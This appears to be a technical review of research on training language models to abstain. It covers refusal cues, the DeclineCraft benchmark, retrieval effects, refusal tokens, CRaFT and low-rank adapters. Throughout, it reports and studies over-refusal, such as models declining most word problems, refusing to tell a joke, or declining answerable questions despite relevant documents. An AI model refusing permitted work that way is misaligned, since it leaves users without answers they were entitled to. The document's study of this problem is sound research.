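Whether a model trained to refuse will also refuse on a new task depends partly on what accompanied the refusals in training. The model can learn to treat an instruction in the prompt, particular words in the question, or the presence of documents as a cue to refuse. It may then stop refusing when the cue is missing, or refuse too often when the cue is present but irrelevant to whether it can answer.

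### A missing instruction

In a side experiment to their work on short and long answers, Wang and colleagues found that abstention did not transfer at all to prompts that lacked an instruction to abstain. They fine-tuned a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's messages.

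The result is surprising because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction, so the test prompts should have looked familiar. If Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning here, as they did for their main models, a possible explanation is that rewards can only strengthen replies the model produces. Suppose the model writes eight replies to each question and, without the instruction, says "I don't know" once in a thousand replies. Fewer than 1% of questions asked without the instruction would then produce a refusal to reward. If the instruction raises the chance of a refusal to one half, nearly every question asked with it would produce one. The model would therefore get almost all its practice at declining from prompts that include the instruction.

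The scoring may also have contributed. A rule-based program marks the short replies, and a model that has not been told to say "I don't know" may word its refusal differently. If it replied that the problem does not give the train's speed, the program might have counted that as a failure. Wang and colleagues name neither the model nor the test questions for this experiment, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

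In the main experiments, where the prompts presumably included the instruction, abstention carried over well to a new factual dataset. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B partly on TriviaQA and tested it on SimpleQA, which consists of difficult short factual questions. The share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 27% to 85%, while the share it answered correctly fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Nearly all of the new refusals therefore replaced wrong answers.

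In other experiments, refusals spread too far. Xu and colleagues' model declined 80% of word problems after fine-tuning on sums, and the Recall Rewrite model declined to tell a joke, citing insufficient information.

One model can show both faults. Suppose that after training a model declines whenever

2u + 3i − 4 > 0,

where u is its doubt about the question, from 0 to 1, and i is 1 if the prompt invites refusals and 0 if it doesn't. With the invitation, the model declines when u is above 0.5. Without it, the score never rises above −2, so the model answers everything, however strong its doubt. Now suppose the model gets the invitation together with a set of word problems, and its doubt is 0.6 for each of them whether or not it could solve it. It declines them all.

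Training rules out only the behavior that its examples contradict. If every rewarded refusal came with an invitation to refuse, the model could learn to refuse only when invited, and refusals may appear too rarely. Refusals may also spread too widely if no example shows the model writing a joke or working through a word problem, since it could learn to decline such requests.

### Words that reveal the label

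The wording of a question can serve as a cue in the same way. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, studied embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions about a home using images from inside it. Some questions can't be answered from the images, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when the home has several white cabinets. Annotators wrote 1,636 unanswerable questions, and the researchers combined them with 1,636 answerable ones from an existing collection.

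They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text, on data of this kind. They also tried versions with random images and no images, and trained two classifiers that received only the question. One classifier weighs individual words, and the other is BERT, a small language model from 2018. In the table, the share of answerable questions that were declined is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

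| System | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27% | 8% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned | 83% | 10% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned, random images | 83% | 11% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned, text only | 86% | 13% | 87% |
| Word-weighting classifier | 85% | 13% | 86% |
| BERT | 86% | 16% | 85% |

The fine-tuned model declined about twice as many of the unanswerable questions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best untuned model in the study, which declined 43% on the full benchmark. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions, without images of the home, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about as well as the fine-tuned model. Words such as "who" and "design" were much more common in one group than in the other. For instance, a question about who put a vase on a table usually concerns something that happened before the images were taken.

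Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model relied on the same words as the classifiers. However, Wu and colleagues also show examples in which the model gave the same reply to a question in different homes, although the right reply depended on what was in each home. Word cues could therefore account for most of the abstention it learned. A stricter test would ask each question about two homes, with the question answerable in only one of them. A system that used only the wording would give the same reply both times, so exactly half of its decisions would be right.

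Prompting had a different effect. When the researchers told the original model to consider abstaining, it declined 76% of the unanswerable questions instead of 29%, but it also declined 58% of the answerable ones instead of 9%. The share of right decisions stayed at about 60%. The prompt moved the threshold without improving discrimination. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because this test used more questions.)

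### Abstention learned from documents

A benchmark can make a question's wording less useful as a clue to whether it can be answered. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern features whose wiki pages appeared after March 2025, while the tested models can retrieve only older pages. One question is how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

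The same language model wrote both groups of questions by nearly the same procedure, and the researchers dropped questions containing words such as "new". A classifier given the phrasing without the names of Minecraft items separated the groups with an AUROC of only 0.57. With the names included, it reached 0.80, so the text still contains some information about which group a question belongs to.

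Thakur and colleagues used these questions to test Abstain-R1 and two Trust-Align models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Trust-Align models were trained with supplied documents rather than on closed-book questions, and learned to answer only from the documents and to abstain if the answer was not in them. DeclineCraft supplies five retrieved passages but also accepts answers from memory, so it differs from the setting the Trust-Align models were trained for.

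The table compares them with the Qwen2.5 chat models they came from. A reply to an unanswerable question counts as declining only if it admits a lack of information, and a claim that the item does not exist counts as an error. For the original models under the standard prompt, the share of answerable questions attempted is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model and prompt | Unanswerable declined | Answerable attempted | Estimated AUROC |
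|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B, standard prompt | 35.7% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Trust-Align 3B, standard prompt | 89.3% | 43.6% | 0.78 |
| Original 7B, standard prompt | 57.0% | 96% | 0.91 |
| Trust-Align 7B, standard prompt | 89.7% | 42.7% | 0.78 |
| Original 3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 0.84 |
| Abstain-R1 3B, its own prompt | 87.7% | 73.1% | 0.90 |

The AUROC estimate assumes that the tendency to decline is normally distributed with the same spread for both groups of questions, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

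Trust-Align mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. After training, the 3B model refused about 83% of the unanswerable questions it had not declined before, and 55% of the answerable questions it had not declined before. The new refusals were better than random, but the model now declined more than half of the questions it should have attempted. The estimated AUROC fell for both model sizes, which suggests that the models got worse at telling answerable from unanswerable questions in this setting.

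After Trust-Align training, accuracy on the answerable questions, counting refusals as failures, fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the 3B model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the 7B model. Accuracy on the questions the 3B model attempted barely changed, from 50.3% before training to 52.2% after, because two effects roughly cancelled out. The trained model attempted somewhat easier questions: the original model scored about 57% on those and 43% on the ones the trained model declined. But the trained model answered the questions it attempted less accurately than the original had. The 7B model shows the same pattern, with a larger drop on the questions it attempted, from about 65% to 57%.

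Failed retrieval can explain only a small part of the over-refusal. Trust-Align declined 56% of the answerable questions, but the retriever found the source passage for 91% of them. Even if Trust-Align's own rule justified declining all the others, they would account for only about 9 of the 56 percentage points. The model must often have declined when the retrieved text contained the answer.

A prompt can produce similar behavior without any training. Thakur and colleagues gave six untuned models one retrieved passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt also let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Retrieval returned the passage that the question was based on in less than half of cases, so many of the refusals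 correctly followed the instruction. Trust-Align's training resembles a permanent passage-only instruction, which users can't remove when they want the model to answer from its own knowledge.

Abstain-R1's results show how much a prompt can add to the apparent effect of training. Its prompt alone raised the original 3B model's refusals on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 75.7%, and training added another 12 points. Training reduced the share of answerable questions the model attempted by fewer than 3 points, which suggests that it also improved the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

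Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along a trade-off between the two rates but not beyond it. Their trade-off line shows the best results from 40 other configurations, many of which used far larger models. The original 3B model started well below that line, so Abstain-R1 could improve a lot without reaching it.

Documents can also make a model answer when it should decline. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one round of retrieval. After more rounds, it found a page about the Magma Cube, stated that the two were the same, and answered from that page. Across 40 configurations, allowing extra retrieval lowered refusals on unanswerable questions from 56% to 46%, while accuracy on answerable ones rose by less than one percentage point. Each question also opens with a short scene from the game. Removing this scene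 made all ten tested models decline more of the unanswerable questions, although the missing fact was no easier to find.

### Closed-book abstention with documents added

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested transfer in the other direction. They applied R-Tuning to Qwen-2.5-7B using questions without documents, then tested it with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones. They also trained a version with only irrelevant documents in the prompt, teaching it to answer if it knew the answer and refuse otherwise. For a mixed version, they added examples that included a relevant document, and the target for these was always the answer.

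A question counts as known if the original model could usually answer it from memory. The table shows the percentage of known and unknown questions that the models declined to answer, calculated from the reported refusal rates and refusal precision.

| Documents in the test prompt | Question | Original | R-Tuning | Irrelevant documents in training | Mixed documents in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
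| None | Known | 0 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| None | Unknown | 5 | 28 | 17 | 3 |
| Ten irrelevant | Known | 36 | 68 | 27 | 2 |
| Ten irrelevant | Unknown | 37 | 76 | 58 | 10 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Known | 0 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Unknown | 0 | 7 | 29 | 0 |

Ten irrelevant documents made the original model decline more than a third of the questions, and it declined known and unknown ones almost equally often. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates. The R-Tuned model declined unknown questions 17 points more often than known ones without documents, but only 8 points more often with irrelevant documents. Most of the extra refusals therefore came from a stronger tendency to decline rather than a better ability to distinguish known from unknown questions.

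Adding irrelevant documents made some of the known questions hard to answer. The original model answered 40% of all questions correctly with no documents, but only 11% with ten irrelevant ones. For the questions that became hard, a refusal may have been better than the reply the model would have given, but it still served the user poorly, because the model could have answered without the documents.

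Training with irrelevant documents in the prompt made the model better at separating unknown questions from known ones when the test prompts also contained irrelevant documents. The gap in refusal rates between the two widened to 31 points, and the model answered 33% of all questions correctly. But its training included no relevant documents, and when one was present, it declined 29% of the questions it could not answer from memory, even though the document could have helped it answer all of those it declined. The share of right answers in this setting fell from 86% for the original model to 64%, compared with 79% after R-Tuning.

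Zhou and colleagues count some of those refusals as correct because they keep the labels based on the model's memory even after adding a relevant document. The 79% overall accuracy they report for the version trained on irrelevant documents therefore overstates how useful that version was.

They also tried a procedure that uses the model's uncertainty with and without documents. It first checks whether the model can answer from memory, then uses the change in uncertainty to judge whether the documents helped, and applies a refusal threshold only if neither source seems sufficient. When the version trained on irrelevant documents was given ten irrelevant documents, it refused 18% of known questions with this procedure, compared with 46% with a single threshold. The procedure also raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.69 to 0.73 and reduced wrong answers to known questions. Changing the threshold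 alone would be unlikely to improve all three measures, so the procedure probably better distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. It requires repeated sampling with and without documents, and thresholds fitted on a separate set of questions.

### Adjustable refusal tokens

Developers can make the threshold for a trained refusal adjustable. Jain and colleagues introduced refusal tokens for this purpose in 2024. In training, each target reply begins with one token if it declines and another if it answers. After reading a new question, the model assigns a probability to the token for declining, and a program can compare that probability with any threshold before the model writes the rest of its reply.

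The program can also add a constant b to the model's score for that token. With two possible tokens, this multiplies the odds of declining, r/(1 − r), by eᵇ. Declining is then more likely than answering when r is above 1/(1 + eᵇ). For instance, setting b to 1.39 lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. A negative b makes the model answer more often.

This adjustment doesn't change the order of the questions, so it moves the threshold but can't improve discrimination. If r is the same for every word problem, no threshold can separate the solvable ones from the rest.

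Refusal tokens may still be useful when the estimate is good but a missing cue has shifted it. In the example with the score 2u + 3i − 4, lowering the cut-off from 0 to −3 for prompts without an invitation makes the model decline again whenever its doubt is above 0.5. A researcher could also rank Wang and colleagues' test questions by the probability their model gave to "I don't know", even though it never chose that reply, to see whether it had lost its ability to recognise unanswerable questions or only its readiness to decline them.

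A developer can also use separate tokens for different reasons to decline. The developer can then lower the threshold for declining because of missing knowledge without making safety refusals more common, provided the model distinguishes between the two reasons.

### Removing contradictory examples

CRaFT instead changes the training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal partly to what they call static conflicts, in which two questions are close together in the model's internal representation but have opposite targets. If the target for one is an answer and the target for the other is "I don't know", training on the second also makes the model more likely to refuse the first.

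To reduce such conflicts, CRaFT measures both how often the model's replies are right and how consistent they are. For questions with free-form answers, it samples ten replies and measures how similar they are. It keeps the known questions with the most consistent replies and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. This widens the gap between the examples the model should answer and those it should decline.

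A second conflict arises because fine-tuning can make a question answerable while its training target is still a refusal. CRaFT looks for such questions by first fine-tuning a copy of the model on questions it already answers reliably. If the copy does better than the original on an unknown question, CRaFT drops that question from the refusals. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below one half. Many of these rises may have been small, so the filter probably also removes questions the model still can't answer.

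CRaFT's filter should help separate questions that get consistent, correct answers from those that get scattered guesses, but it is less suited to confident mistakes. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten replies, its accuracy is zero but its consistency is perfect, so CRaFT ranks the question last among the candidates for refusal and will probably leave it out. The user needs a refusal there more than on a question where the model's replies already disagree.

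On a new dataset, Natural Questions, CRaFT improved discrimination only slightly over plain refusal-aware tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered slightly more questions with almost the same selective accuracy, so most of the change was in its threshold for refusing. If the source data contain only short questions, the CRaFT filter also has no examples of jokes or long mathematical working to protect, which may be why Son and colleagues still saw large falls on GSM8K after using it.

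### Mixing in ordinary tasks

Adding ordinary requests with full answers gives the model examples that contradict a rule of declining everything unfamiliar. GSM8K scores recovered after later safety tuning, which suggests that such examples can undo much of the damage, although that experiment did not isolate their effect.

The two versions that Zhou and colleagues trained with documents give more direct evidence about the threshold. The mixed version added training examples whose target was always an answer. With ten irrelevant documents in the test prompt, this cut refusals of known questions from 27% to 2%, but it also cut refusals of unknown ones from 58% to 10%. Again assuming normal distributions, the estimated AUROC was about 0.7 for both versions. The added examples evidently moved the threshold and left discrimination roughly unchanged, though the estimate for the mixed version is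 based on very few refusals.

Ordinary tasks in the training mixture can teach the model a new shortcut. If every mathematics problem in the mixture has a full solution as its target, the model can learn to attempt all mathematics problems, including those with missing information. This protects its score on solvable problems, but it removes correct refusals along with mistaken ones. To help the model tell which mathematics problems to attempt, the mixture needs both problems it should attempt and problems it should decline, worded as similarly as possible.

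The variety of training tasks matters as well as the number of examples. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether it knew the answer to a question. Its estimates ranked GSM8K problems better after training on four other tasks than after training on trivia alone. Those tasks included both successes and failures, so the training data showed when the model was likely to be right. R-Tuning's multi-task result is weaker evidence because it wasn't compared with training on a single dataset.

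### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter limits how fine-tuning can change a model. The original weights stay fixed, and training adds the product of two much smaller matrices to some of them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the new matrix is

W + BA,

where B has d rows and k columns, and A has k rows and d columns. If d is 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 16.8 million numbers in this matrix. With k set to 16, the adapter has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

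Brahman and colleagues (*The Art of Saying No*, 2024) found that fine-tuning chat models directly could cause over-refusal and reduce general abilities, while low-rank adapters gave a better balance between declining and other abilities. Their training data covered several reasons not to comply, including safety, so the result is only indirect evidence about "I don't know" training on factual questions.

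A small change to the weights can still change behavior broadly. Adding a single direction to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests, and even a very small adapter could learn to produce such a direction on many kinds of prompt. A small adapter limits how much training can disturb the original model more directly than it limits where refusals appear. This may protect stored facts and the habit of working through problems in writing.

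The better balance could therefore come from choosing more accurately which questions to decline, from refusing less often overall, or from less damage to the answers. A researcher could separate these explanations by adjusting the adapter model and the fully tuned model until they decline the same share of questions, then comparing which questions each declines and how well each answers the rest. A developer can also switch the adapter on only for short factual questions and use the original model for everything else. That would prevent the refusals from spreading to other tasks, but it would not improve the model's choice of which factual questions to decline.
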